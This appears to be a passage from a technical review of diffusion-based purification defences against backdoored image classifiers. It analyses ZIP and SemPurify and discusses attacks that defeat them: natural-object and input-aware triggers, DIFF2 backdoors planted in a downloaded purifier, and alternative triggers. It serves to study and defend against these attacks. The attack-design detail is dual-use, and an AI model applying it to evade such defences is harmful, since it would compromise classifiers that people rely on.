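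"Zero-shot" means the defender needs no knowledge of the trigger and no sample images, clean or triggered. ZIP uses an existing general-purpose diffusion model, which in these experiments is one published by OpenAI. Like ShrinkPad, ZIP doesn't query the suspect classifier until the rewritten image is ready.

### Splitting an image into coarse and fine parts

The guidance comes from a method for repairing damaged photographs called DDNM, which Wang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*, introduced. It uses a pair of operations, A and A†. For blurring, A is average pooling, which replaces each block of n×n pixels with its average. A†, the pseudo-inverse of A, restores the original size by copying each average to every pixel of its block. Any image x is then the sum of two parts:

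x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x

I is the operation that leaves an image unchanged. The coarse part, A†Ax, is a blocky version of the image. The fine part, (I − A†A)x, is each pixel's difference from its block's average. If a 2×2 block has brightness values of 200, 180, 160 and 100, the average is 160. The coarse part is 160 in all four places, and the fine part is +40, +20, 0 and −60. Pooling erases the fine part because the differences within a block add up to zero.

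To restore a picture from its pooled version y, DDNM runs the reverse diffusion process from pure noise. At each step the network estimates the finished picture, x̂, and DDNM replaces this estimate with a corrected one:

x* = A†y + (I − A†A)x̂

The correction shifts each block so that its average matches y, while keeping the differences the network predicted within the block. If the network predicts 150, 130, 120 and 100 for the block above, the average is 125, so the correction adds 35 to each value, giving 185, 165, 155 and 135. The process then continues from x* to the next, less noisy step. Pooling the finished picture gives exactly y, which is what someone restoring an old photograph wants.

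### Leaving out the trigger

A defender who pools a triggered image gets y = A(x + p), where p is the change that the trigger makes to the clean image x. To recover x, the correction would also have to subtract the trigger's coarse part:

x* = A†y − A†Ap + (I − A†A)x̂

The defender doesn't know p, so ZIP leaves out the term A†Ap. This makes the correction the same as DDNM's, except that Shi and colleagues write it for the noisy image rather than for the estimate x̂. The diffusion model never receives the fine part of the trigger, so that part can't come back. The coarse part is still in y, and the correction puts it back into the image at every step.

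Shi and colleagues give three reasons why leaving out the term should do little harm. First, in the noisy form of the correction, the term is multiplied by √ᾱ_t, which is close to zero when the reverse process begins. Second, attackers usually make triggers faint or small compared with the picture to keep the backdoor hidden. Third, Zeng and colleagues found that most known triggers contain strong high frequencies, which pooling removes.

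These reasons are weaker than they look. The factor √ᾱ_t shrinks the picture's coarse part as much as the trigger's, so the trigger is no fainter relative to the picture. The factor also rises to 1 by the end of the process. Even faint triggers can work, as in the blended attacks. A trigger with strong high frequencies can also have a coarse part, as a white square does.

The paper acknowledges that the omission matters more as √ᾱ_t grows, and therefore relaxes the correction in the later steps. Written for the estimated picture, the result is a weighted average of the corrected and uncorrected estimates:

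x̃ = (1 − ᾱ_t^λ) x* + ᾱ_t^λ x̂

Early on, ᾱ_t is small and the blurred image determines almost everything. Towards the end, the diffusion model increasingly follows its own estimate and can change even the block averages. The defender chooses λ. At λ = 0 the blurred image has no influence, and at very large values the correction applies in full almost until the end. With the common noise schedule, the uncorrected estimate's weight at step 100 is about 80% if λ is 2, but only about a third if λ is 10.

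### Which triggers should get through

The effect of 2×2 pooling on a trigger depends on its average within each block:

| Change made by the trigger to one 2×2 block | Block average | What remains after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| +a and −a in a checkerboard | 0 | Nothing |
| +a in one pixel | a/4 | +a/4 in all four pixels |
| +a in all four pixels | a | +a in all four pixels |

Pooling removes the checkerboard completely and leaves the uniform block unchanged, regardless of how strong either pattern is. For random noise that is independent from pixel to pixel and averages to zero, n×n pooling leaves on average 1/n² of the energy (the sum of the squared changes), which is 25% for 2×2 blocks, about 6% for 4×4 and 1.6% for 8×8.

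Whether a pattern survives pooling depends on its position and size as well as its strength. A solid 2×2 patch that lies exactly on one pooling block survives 2×2 pooling, but if it straddles four blocks, each keeps only a quarter of the change. Larger blocks erase coarser patterns, but they also leave more of the object for the diffusion model to generate.

ZIP should therefore have most difficulty with triggers that change slowly across the image, such as a colour tint, a solid patch several blocks wide or a smooth wave. Even with 4×4 pooling, a wave that repeats every 16 pixels keeps about 90% of its contrast in the block averages. Relaxing the correction late in the process helps only if the diffusion model treats the leftover pattern as unnatural, and it is unlikely to treat a pair of sunglasses that way. The image also contains little noise by that stage, so the model is more likely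 to change fine texture than broad shading.

Pooling preserves smooth triggers like those Zeng and colleagues designed to evade a detector. Shi and colleagues did not test ZIP against Zeng's triggers.

A 2026 re-test by Yu and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that the cartoon trigger's broad shapes survive pooling. They blended the cartoon at half the strength of the noise trigger, yet after ZIP the cartoon had the higher attack success rate on Imagenette (15.77% against 4.58%) and GTSRB (11.55% against 3.42%). On CIFAR-10 both rates were below 2%. *BadToken* (2025) tested ZIP on a backdoored model that describes images and found that triggers, especially patches, largely kept the features that activate the backdoor.

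### What the theoretical bound covers

Shi and colleagues were concerned that the error from leaving out the trigger might build up over many steps. They compare ZIP's working image with an ideal one to which they add the trigger's coarse part, scaled by √ᾱ_t. With δ_t as the difference between the two after pooling, they derive

‖δ_t‖ ≤ [(1 − ᾱ_t) √α_{t+1} / √(1 − ᾱ_{t+1})] · ‖A‖ · ‖ε′_{t+1}‖

Here α_{t+1} is 1 − β_{t+1}, ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which pooling can increase an image's norm, and ε′ is the change in the predicted noise that the coarse trigger causes. The factor in square brackets, which they call small, is close to 1 at the start of the reverse process and falls to zero only at the end. Before then, the bound is tight only if ε′ is small. They argue that ε′ is small because the diffusion model was never trained on the trigger, but they don't measure it.

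The reference image in this comparison contains the trigger. A small δ_t therefore means that ZIP's output is close to a clean picture plus the trigger's coarse part, at least in its block averages. For the finished image, they obtain

output = x₀ + A†Ap + δ′₀, with Aδ′₀ = 0

where x₀ is the ideal purified image. This is the result that the pooling example suggests, since the coarse trigger remains in full. The condition on δ′₀ says only that the remaining error averages to zero in each block, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the diffusion model has restored the right fine detail either. The derivation also covers only the version without λ.

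### How much relaxing the correction contributes

Experiments on Imagenette suggest that λ matters a great deal. The table gives CA / ASR / PA in percent. "Blur and DiffPure" blurs the image before DiffPure adds and removes noise, and "Blur and DDNM" restores the blurred image with the full correction at every step.

| Treatment | BadNets patch | Blended noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.99 / 94.53 / 14.98 | 86.14 / 99.85 / 10.19 |
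| Blur alone | 81.47 / 16.45 / 79.94 | 78.95 / 79.41 / 25.57 |
| DiffPure | 78.85 / 91.41 / 18.11 | 80.63 / 43.82 / 56.68 |
| Blur and DiffPure | 75.13 / 10.16 / 74.31 | 75.89 / 13.53 / 73.98 |
| Blur and DDNM | 84.56 / 9.14 / 82.24 | 85.37 / 93.37 / 15.46 |
| ZIP | 84.05 / 7.55 / 83.97 | 81.42 / 8.35 / 78.36 |

DDNM did nearly as well as ZIP against the patch trigger, but it left the noise trigger with an attack success rate of 93.37%, higher than after blurring alone. Shi and colleagues explain that DDNM restores the attack pattern. It may turn the faint blotches left by pooling into something close to the original noise.

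ZIP and DDNM used the same blur and diffusion steps here. Their corrections differ only in the trigger term, so ZIP's relaxed correction probably cut the attack success rate to 8.35%. It also lowered clean accuracy by about four points compared with DDNM, because it let the diffusion model change the picture more. The result against noise therefore depends less on the blur than the description of ZIP suggests, and more on letting the model depart from the blurred image.

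### Choosing the transformation

ZIP can also use greyscale conversion as its A. A then averages each pixel's red, green and blue values instead of averaging blocks, and A† copies the average back to all three channels. This erases a trigger that shifts colours without changing any pixel's average, but leaves a grey pattern unchanged. The next table compares the transformations on Imagenette, again as CA / ASR / PA in percent.

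| Transformation | BadNets | Blended noise | PhysicalBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 pooling | 84.05 / 7.55 / 83.97 | 84.05 / 26.11 / 63.46 | 90.24 / 22.88 / 79.89 |
| 4×4 pooling | 82.77 / 7.15 / 82.39 | 81.42 / 8.35 / 78.36 | 87.26 / 10.91 / 86.54 |
| 8×8 pooling | 72.38 / 13.41 / 72.50 | 71.03 / 7.69 / 67.13 | 76.58 / 19.43 / 76.43 |
| Greyscale | 70.52 / 10.79 / 68.61 | 79.79 / 99.40 / 10.59 | 76.66 / 17.51 / 74.87 |

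The results for blended noise fit the energy calculation. Going from 2×2 to 4×4 blocks removes most of the remaining noise, and ASR falls from 26.11% to 8.35%. With 8×8 blocks there is little left to remove, and the main effect is a loss of about ten points of clean accuracy. For PhysicalBA, ASR rises again at 8×8, possibly because the classifier tends to give the target label to badly reconstructed images. The trigger probably isn't the cause, because the classifier is about as accurate on triggered images (76.43%) as on clean ones (76.58%).

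The main results on Imagenette use 2×2 pooling for BadNets and 4×4 pooling for the other two attacks. Shi and colleagues also set λ to 2 for blended noise and to 10 for the two patch attacks. A zero-shot defender doesn't know which attack to expect and would have to use the same settings for all of them. Using one block size hardly matters, since 4×4 pooling works well against all three attacks. Using one λ probably matters more, but Shi and colleagues don't report results for that case.

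### Results on three datasets

In the main tests, a ResNet-34 learned each backdoor from a training set with 5% poisoned images. The patches were random patterns of 2×2 pixels on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 9×9 pixels on Imagenette. The blended trigger was random noise at a strength of 0.2. ZIP used blurring on GTSRB and Imagenette, and the average of a blurring and a greyscale correction on CIFAR-10. The table covers CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

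| Dataset and attack | No defence | Blur alone | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 82.31 / 99.98 / 10.00 | 58.19 / 21.78 / 53.47 | 78.97 / 5.53 / 79.10 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 80.26 / 99.96 / 10.03 | 55.91 / 3.04 / 49.91 | 72.62 / 7.75 / 57.98 |
| CIFAR-10, PhysicalBA | 85.30 / 98.73 / 11.20 | 41.84 / 1.09 / 41.37 | 80.10 / 4.33 / 80.33 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 96.53 / 99.99 / 5.70 | 95.98 / 7.33 / 95.11 | 96.18 / 6.19 / 96.03 |
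| GTSRB, blended | 96.58 / 99.89 / 5.79 | 93.68 / 11.07 / 73.91 | 95.74 / 8.53 / 81.27 |
| GTSRB, PhysicalBA | 96.83 / 100 / 5.70 | 91.00 / 5.53 / 90.53 | 95.44 / 6.57 / 94.91 |

Restoration helped most on CIFAR-10, where blurring alone lowered clean accuracy to between 42% and 58%. On GTSRB, the classifier classified blurred signs almost as accurately as sharp ones, and ZIP improved little on blurring against the patches. Blended noise was the hardest case on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, ZIP stopped the backdoor from producing the target label, but only 57.98% of the triggered images were classified correctly.

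The ASR figures seem to include images of the target class, which makes the defence look less effective than it is. For BadNets on GTSRB, PA and ASR add up to more than 100%, so some images must count towards both, and these can only be target-class images that were classified correctly. That class makes up 5.7% of the set. If the classifier labelled all of it correctly, the trigger and ordinary errors would account for only about half a percentage point of the 6.19% ASR. If Shi and colleagues counted the same way on Imagenette, where about a tenth of the images belong to the target class, an ASR of 7% or 8% is about what they would get if the trigger were completely removed.

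ShrinkPad, the other baseline, failed against PhysicalBA on all three datasets, leaving an ASR of at least 90.50%. On GTSRB the ASR was 100%, whereas Yu and colleagues later measured 3.04%. ShrinkPad didn't lower the clean accuracy of Shi and colleagues' PhysicalBA model, so this network had evidently learned to handle shrunken and shifted signs. This supports the suspicion that Yu and colleagues' version of the attack on GTSRB was not really hardened.

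In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, BDMAE did better than ZIP against the BadNets patch, with a CA of 81.44% and an ASR of 1.12%, but its ASR against blended noise was 99.88%.

The strong results on Imagenette may be partly due to the choice of diffusion model. OpenAI trained its general image models largely on ImageNet, the source of Imagenette's photographs. Shi and colleagues expect ZIP to work less well on specialised images, and suggest using a more suitable diffusion model or fine-tuning one on such images. Fine-tuning would require clean data, which ZIP was meant to avoid.

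### Making ZIP faster

Running all the steps of the reverse process for each image would be very slow. ZIP needs only 20 steps because it uses DDIM, the sampling method that also speeds up SampDetox. Even so, purifying and classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 2.3 seconds on a consumer graphics card. BDFirewall was up to 111 times faster in the comparison that assumed 1,000 steps for ZIP, so its advantage over the 20-step version would be much smaller.

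Shi and colleagues then arranged 64 small images in a mosaic of 256×256 pixels and purified them together, which cut the time to about 0.07 seconds per image. For images that arrive one at a time, they suggest running a quick detector first and purifying only those it flags. In a test where 5% of the images carried a trigger, they report that this took about 0.06 seconds per image. That figure is hard to explain, because purifying 5% of the images at 2.3 seconds each would alone average more than 0.11 seconds per image. Perhaps the detector flagged only a few of the triggered images, and the rest reached the classifier with their triggers intact.

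### Describing the picture to the restorer

ZIP's diffusion model has only the blurred image to work from, so it may turn a blurred church into a plausible building with the wrong details. SemPurify, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2026, also tells the restorer what the picture shows. It works as follows:

1. An image-tagging model, the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), examines the original image. Its encoder produces embeddings, lists of numbers that describe the image's visual features, and a second part turns these into tags such as "church", "tower" and "sky".
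2. A linear transformation such as blurring disrupts the trigger.
3. A text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion, generates a new image from noise. It receives the tags as its text prompt and the embeddings through additional layers. The blurred image enters through ControlNet, an add-on network that makes the generated picture follow a given layout.

During training, the text-to-image model stays fixed, and only the parts that feed in the guidance learn. They learn to lower the usual noise-prediction loss:

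L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, x⁺, S_e, S_t)‖²

Here ε is the noise added to z_t, a compressed version of the image, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of that noise. x⁺ is the blurred image, S_e the embeddings and S_t the tags. Yu and colleagues took these parts from the published *SeeSR* (2023) network, which sharpens low-quality photographs, and did not adapt it to any of the test datasets.

ZIP forces the output's block averages to match the blurred image, at least in the early steps. SemPurify instead uses ControlNet to steer the generator with the blurred image, so the output doesn't have to contain the coarse trigger or the object, which is why the additional guidance matters. Averaged over five attacks, SemPurify's PA was between 82.57% and 85.76% on the three datasets, the highest of the six defences in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

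### Embeddings against tags

Yu and colleagues measured what each kind of guidance contributes by running SemPurify on Imagenette with the tags alone, the embeddings alone and both together. The table gives CA / ASR / PA in percent.

| Trigger | Tags only | Embeddings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 68.84 / 0.16 / 69.22 | 83.21 / 1.07 / 83.36 | 83.18 / 0.99 / 83.18 |
| Blended noise | 70.92 / 0.02 / 70.77 | 84.02 / 0.31 / 81.98 | 84.38 / 0.28 / 82.64 |
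| Blended elephant | 56.78 / 0.31 / 60.22 | 73.42 / 6.96 / 72.58 | 79.36 / 6.11 / 77.65 |
| WaNet | 65.75 / 0.39 / 65.37 | 82.39 / 1.80 / 82.70 | 76.94 / 1.55 / 76.91 |

Tags alone gave the lowest ASR in every row, but clean accuracy was at least 13 points lower than with embeddings alone. A tag such as "church" doesn't specify which church, and the generator presumably fills in details that the classifier doesn't recognise. For the BadNets patch, the lower ASR has little practical value because the classifier was as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones in all three versions.

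Yu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of guidance complement each other. The elephant results support this, since adding the tags to the embeddings raised CA by six points and PA by five. For the patch and the noise, the tags made almost no difference. For WaNet, they seem to have lowered PA from 82.70% to 76.91%. However, the main results give a PA of 82.34% for what should be the same WaNet test, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. The ablation also lacks a version with no guidance, which would have shown how much the blurred image achieves by itself.

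The elephant row also points to a possible weakness. SemPurify computes the embeddings from the image before blurring, so they can retain information about the trigger that the blur removes. ASR was between 6% and 7% in both versions that used embeddings, and 0.31% with tags alone. The embeddings may have given the generator some information about the elephant, although the rougher restoration with tags alone might also have destroyed more of it.

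### If the trigger misleads the tagger

Yu and colleagues assume that no attacker has tampered with the tagger. But even an untampered tagger can tag a triggered image incorrectly, and SemPurify gives it the whole image, including the trigger.

The paper shows the tags for one such image, a church with a BadNets patch that makes the classifier label it "dog". The patch added two tags, "daylight" and "lead to", neither related to dogs. Yu and colleagues write that RAM's output stays largely stable across the attacks they tested, but they don't report how often the tags changed or how far the embeddings moved. The high PA in their main results is indirect evidence that the tagger rarely made serious errors.

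However, none of the tested attacks was designed to make the tagger, RAM, produce a wrong tag. A small random patch should not make RAM report a dog, because RAM never learned to associate the two. The blended elephant is a harder test because it shows a recognisable object, but Imagenette has no class for elephants. If RAM added the tag "elephant", the classifier might give a wrong label, but probably not the attacker's target label. An attacker could instead blend in a faint picture of a dog, or compute a perturbation that makes RAM report one. RAM is publicly available, so the attacker could prepare such an image without access to the defender's system.

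The generator might then add dog-like features to the picture, and even a classifier without a backdoor could label the result "dog". Wrong tags can have this kind of effect when photographs are sharpened. In an example from *SRSR* (2025), a segmentation model wrongly found a tray and a sink in a low-quality picture of plates, and the restored image misrepresented both the plates and the surface beneath them. In SemPurify, the blurred image and the embeddings would counteract a false tag, but the embeddings come from the same network and triggered image as the tag, so they could be wrong too.

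A direct test would be to give SemPurify false tags and count how often the final label matches them. Tagging the blurred image instead of the original would keep the trigger's fine detail from the tagger, though a faint dog with broad, smooth shapes would still reach it. The tagger in *SeeSR* should cope with some blur, because it is a version of RAM fine-tuned to give the same tags and embeddings for a degraded image as for the sharp one.

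## Triggers and attacks that defeat generative purification

SemPurify depends on a tagger that describes the picture correctly. Like every generative purifier, it also depends on the trigger being unlike the images that the generator has learned to produce. A diffusion model trained on photographs tends to replace a square of random pixels in one corner with something more common, because few of its training images contain such a square. It is less likely to remove a trigger that looks like a flower, because many of its training images contain flowers.

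### Natural objects as triggers

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses ordinary objects as triggers. These VSSC triggers are meant to survive blur, compression and noise. In one example, an image-editing model adds a red flower to a photograph of a dog. The flower is large enough to survive distortion, fits the scene and looks different in every image. The trigger is also meant to work through a camera, so an attacker can hold up a real flower instead of editing the image. Wang and colleagues expect the variation between images to make the backdoor tolerate altered triggers, as the random shifts did in Li and colleagues' enhanced attack.

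A natural trigger, such as a red flower, is difficult to remove for purifiers such as ZIP that rewrite the image without querying the classifier. Some clean photographs also contain red flowers, which a faithful purifier should preserve, but it cannot distinguish them from flowers an attacker added. The added flower came from a generative model, so another generative model will probably reproduce it. The attacker risks discovery, however, because a clean photograph of a red flower may also activate the backdoor.

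In September 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested defences against VSSC on ImageNet-10 and, on CIFAR-10, against input-aware triggers, which differ from image to image. The table gives CA / ASR in percent.

| Trigger | No defence | ShrinkPad | ZIP | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSSC, ImageNet-10 | 84.17 / 91.61 | 68.50 / 58.90 | 66.90 / 41.20 | 78.73 / 5.13 |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 90.56 / 98.12 | 69.90 / 47.30 | 77.60 / 31.40 | 86.03 / 16.34 |

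ZIP more than halved VSSC's success rate, but 41.20% of the triggered images still received the target label. Ordinary errors would probably account for only about four percentage points of that.

The trigger's natural look may not explain why ZIP failed against VSSC. In the same paper's ImageNet-10 results, ZIP left an ASR of 88.12% for the blended trigger and 81.36% for the label-consistent one, and neither looks natural. Its average ASR over the five standard attacks was 42.61%, almost the same as for VSSC. Because ZIP performed poorly in this set-up in general, the experiment can't separate the effect of a natural trigger from whatever caused the other failures.

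TRIM did much better, probably because it reacts to changes in the label rather than to whether an object looks plausible, and because a flower beside a dog is easy to outline. Some natural triggers, such as the smile used in *FaceHack*, are harder to cut out. The smile is part of the face that the classifier has to recognise, so neither TRIM nor a generator could easily remove it and leave the person identifiable. The experiments with TRIM don't include a trigger of this kind.

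Yu and colleagues also call their blended cartoons "semantic", because the cartoons show recognisable figures. But a translucent Hello Kitty over a truck doesn't belong in the scene, and a generator may well remove it. ZIP cut this trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.62% to 1.23%. SemPurify had the highest PA against the cartoons on all three datasets, between 77.65% and 83.16%, and Yu and colleagues conclude that its guidance works even when the trigger has semantic content. That may not hold for VSSC, because the tagger would correctly report a flower, and that tag could lead the generator to paint it back.

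### Triggers that differ from image to image

BDMAE and TRIM must repaint the trigger separately from the object, which is harder when the trigger consists of scattered curves or shapes. TRIM's highest ASR in the standard single-target tests was 16.34%, against input-aware triggers. BDMAE did only slightly better against these triggers in the separate experiments in *Mask and Restore*.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy offer two reasons for TRIM's result. Triggers that differ so much are less likely to match anything in TRIM's cache of earlier decisions, and they are harder to isolate as regions. The first reason seems weak, because TRIM tests any segment that matches nothing in the cache. A missing match should therefore slow TRIM down without making it less accurate, though accuracy could suffer if a segment wrongly matches something TRIM has stored as harmless.

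Splitting a trigger into several fragments isn't enough to defeat TRIM either. TRIM cut the ASR of a distributed trigger, which consists of separate pieces, from 88.21% to 2.03%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that removing some of the pieces can weaken the rest enough to change the label. Perhaps the fragments of an input-aware trigger are more redundant, so the backdoor still works when one is missing. The segmentation may also miss these fragments. At TRIM's area limit, it finds only about four segments in a CIFAR-10 image and discards very small ones, so a thin curve may never become its own segment.

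ZIP processes each image separately and doesn't look for regions, so changing the trigger between images shouldn't by itself make it less effective. The remaining 31.40% more likely reflects how much of the bold curves survived blurring and restoration. SampDetox's success against faint sample-specific noise supports this explanation, since that noise also differs from image to image.

### A purifier with a backdoor of its own

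Training a diffusion model is expensive, so most defenders download one. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, note that training one standard model on photographs of bedrooms took more than two weeks on eight graphics cards. Their attack, DIFF2, targets the purifier and leaves the classifier alone. They consider two kinds of attacker:

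- The first publishes a backdoored diffusion model and waits for someone to use it as a purifier. This attacker neither controls nor knows the victim's classifier, and designs the trigger with a substitute.
- The second slips triggered images into the data that a victim uses to fine-tune an honest diffusion model.

The experiments concern the removal of adversarial perturbations, and the classifier has no backdoor. In the main version of DIFF2, the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that is itself an adversarial perturbation, so it can mislead a classifier without any help. An honest purifier removes it. The backdoored purifier φ* instead behaves as follows:

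φ*(x) ≈ x for clean images, and φ*(x_r) ≈ x_r for images with the trigger r

The trigger therefore passes through intact, while the purifier still cleans other images. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that received any wrong label or a chosen target label. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, here sorted into eight classes.

| Dataset | Any wrong label, honest purifier | Any wrong label, backdoored purifier | Target label, honest purifier | Target label, backdoored purifier |
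|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.6 | 81.7 | 10.4 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.6 | 94.1 | 0.8 | 77.2 |
| CelebA | 37.2 | 70.5 | 18.7 | 62.1 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the failures with the purifier that had no backdoor were ordinary errors, since the classifier also mislabelled 10.8% of clean images after purification. The usual checks would not reveal the backdoored purifier, because clean accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 89.0%, and accuracy on images with other adversarial perturbations fell by about two points. Changing the amount of noise didn't help much. The attack success rate stayed around 78% between 25 and 125 steps, because the purifier had learned to restore the trigger from a noisy image.

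The attack was less reliable when the victim's classifier differed greatly from the attacker's substitute. With a ResNet-18 as the substitute, the targeted attack made a vision transformer give the target label only 10.4% of the time. Adding a transformer to the substitutes raised this to 36.5%. On large ImageNet photographs, targeted ASR was 70.2% for a ResNet-50 and 41.6% for a vision transformer. The second kind of attacker needed little access. When 1% of the fine-tuning images carried the trigger, 74.9% of triggered test images received a wrong label.

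In another version of DIFF2, the trigger is a 5×5 patch that does not affect the classifier on its own, but the purifier adds an adversarial perturbation to any image that contains it. With one common type of diffusion model, the classifier then assigned the target label to 73.8% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. But clean accuracy fell from 89.2% to 80.6%, which a careful user might notice, and training often collapsed. Li, Pang and colleagues suspect that learning to return most images unchanged while altering others interferes with normal denoising.

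### Countermeasures against a dishonest purifier

Li, Pang and colleagues first tried limiting how far each purified pixel could move from its original value. With a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255, the attack still succeeded 85.6% of the time. This is unsurprising because the main version's trigger is already in the incoming image, and the limit helps preserve it. The limit also made the purifier ineffective against other adversarial images, on which accuracy was only 33.4%.

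Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on perturbed images with their correct labels, worked better. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, targeted ASR was 10.0%, about chance level, but clean accuracy was only around 80%. An attacker who expected this defence could raise targeted ASR to 28.1% by using an adversarially trained substitute model and a stronger trigger.

The defender can also test the diffusion model before using it. Li, Pang and colleagues propose a test that adds so much noise to clean images that almost nothing of them remains, then lets the model generate new pictures from the noise. A model without a backdoor should produce varied pictures that the classifier assigns to many classes. A model with a targeted backdoor tends to produce pictures with the trigger, so the classifier assigns the target label unusually often. The researchers compared ten models without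 backdoors to ten with them. The two groups differed clearly for targeted attacks but overlapped when the attacker wanted any wrong label. The researchers don't expect the test to catch the version with the harmless patch.

Older detectors for backdoored diffusion models were built for image generation rather than purification. Elijah looks for a trigger in the random noise from which an image generator starts, and is designed for triggers that produce one particular picture. Li, Pang and colleagues argue that this makes it ineffective against DIFF2, although they give no measurements. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports recovering triggers more accurately than Elijah, but it also concerns backdoors in image generation. *TooBad* (2026), an attack on image generators, uses a trigger optimised for the starting noise to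 insert backdoors about ten times faster.

DIFF2's experiments don't cover ZIP-like purifiers or backdoored classifiers. Attacking both networks might be easier, because the purifier would only have to preserve a trigger that the classifier already responds to. In the DataElixir experiment, which comes close to this case, a diffusion model trained on images with a BadNets patch restored that patch. Nobody seems to have tested whether ZIP is harder to attack through its purifier, but it might be, because it starts from noise that the defender draws and receives only a blurred version of the trigger.

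### Other patterns that activate the backdoor

The attacks described so far use the trigger from training. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that a backdoored network also responds to other patterns, which they call alternative triggers. They reason that a network compresses many different images into similar internal features, so several changes to an image can have the same internal effect as the original trigger.

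They estimate this effect by comparing the average features of clean images, μ_clean, with those of the same images after adding the trigger, μ_trig:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

The vector d is the "backdoor direction". In a BadNets model on CIFAR-10, moving the features of 100 clean images along d by 60% of the distance that the real trigger covers raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to about 90%. The images themselves were not changed. The next step was to search, separately for each image, for a small perturbation that raises the target label's probability and moves the features along d.

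This search still found working triggers in models treated with BAN or NAD, two methods that fine-tune a backdoored model to remove its backdoor. On CIFAR-10, BAN reduced the original trigger's ASR to between 8% and 21%, but alternative triggers succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After NAD, the ASR was 7% to 10% for the original trigger and 63% to 85% for the alternatives. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images containing the original trigger gave similar results for most attacks.

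Whether these perturbations use the backdoor is less clear. The search can change each pixel value by up to 32 levels out of 255, four times the limit in the DIFF2 tests, and classifiers without backdoors are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Running the same search on a network without a backdoor would be a fair comparison, but the paper's main text reports only how clean networks respond to the original triggers.

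Two of the paper's results add to the doubt. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the original WaNet trigger succeeded only 60.29% of the time, while the alternative triggers succeeded every time, which suggests that the alternatives don't depend only on the backdoor the model learned. When Abad and colleagues searched for perturbations that produce any wrong label, the backdoor's target label was among the least common results. They conclude that the backdoor region exists but is not close to most images.

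Movement along d also isn't enough to identify a backdoor effect. An ordinary adversarial perturbation aimed at the target class might move features the same way, because d leads towards features that the network labels as that class. At one point, the paper defines the backdoor region as all features that receive the target label, which would include those of genuine members of the class.

An earlier paper, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), deals with this problem more directly. It also searches for perturbations that reactivate the backdoor in repaired models, but penalises those that also work on a more thoroughly repaired network, which stands in for a clean model. Perturbations made for one repaired model succeeded on models repaired by other methods 32.1% of the time on average. This result is weaker, but it is better evidence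 that some of the original backdoor remains.

Abad and colleagues write that filters that look for trigger patterns in the input are ineffective against alternative triggers "by design", because the new patterns look different, but they tested only methods that repair the model. Their argument applies to a filter that searches for a known patch, whereas ZIP and SampDetox rewrite every image in the same way, without using any knowledge of the original trigger. An alternative trigger also resembles the adversarial perturbations that DiffPure was built to remove.

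The perturbation may be strong, however. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changed by the full 32 levels, the squared change ‖p‖² would be about 194 on the scale that diffusion models use, compared with 27 for a white 3×3 patch on grey. A perturbation of 8 levels would give only 12. Light noise would therefore hide the 32-level perturbation poorly, although the network might still stop responding to it after the denoiser altered it.

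Alternative triggers matter to purification mainly because the defender could lose the advantage of choosing the rewriting method after the attacker has chosen a trigger. An attacker who can find new triggers for the finished network can wait to see which purifier the defender uses, then look for a trigger that survives it. The current method for finding such triggers requires the network's parameters and a separate search for each image. The company that trained the classifier has those parameters, but an insider who only contributed training images does not.

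### Attackers who know the purifier

Published tests in which an attacker optimises a backdoor trigger against a diffusion purifier seem rare. Yu and colleagues evaluated SemPurify only against existing attacks, and the main experiments with TRIM also used only existing attacks. The attacks' low success rates show how well the defences handle triggers not designed to defeat them. ShrinkPad also looked strong in such tests until its creators trained backdoors to survive it.

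A diffusion purifier is harder to prepare for, because it adds fresh noise every time and may remove the trigger completely. A simple inequality shows what the attacker needs. Let D(x) be the purifier's random output for an image x, p the change made by the trigger, F the classifier and t the target label. However the attacker trained the classifier,

P[F(D(x + p)) = t] − P[F(D(x)) = t] ≤ TV(D(x + p), D(x))

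The left side is how much the trigger raises the chance of the target label. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two outputs have the same distribution and 1 if an observer could always tell them apart. If the purifier removes every trace of the trigger, the right side is zero, so no amount of training helps the attacker.

For purifiers such as DiffPure, the amount of noise sets an upper limit on this distance, since the denoiser can't recover information the noise has destroyed. But for the white 3×3 patch, the limit is still about 0.97 after 300 steps on the common noise schedule. The defence therefore depends on the denoiser, and an attacker could look for a pattern it preserves.

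Work on adversarial examples shows that weak tests can give misleading results. *CLIPure* (2025) purifies an image's internal representation in CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, rather than the image's pixels. A software setting limited the paper's gradient-based attacks, so the paper also used Square Attack, which needs only the model's confidence scores. Under Square Attack, one version of the defence classified only 3.32% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a version based on diffusion remained effective.

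Adaptive tests of other backdoor defences have had mixed results. *GARD* (2026), which repairs image-text models, reports that its defence still worked against an attacker who simulated the repair during training to try to make the backdoor survive it. This result is weak evidence about purification, which leaves the backdoor in the network.

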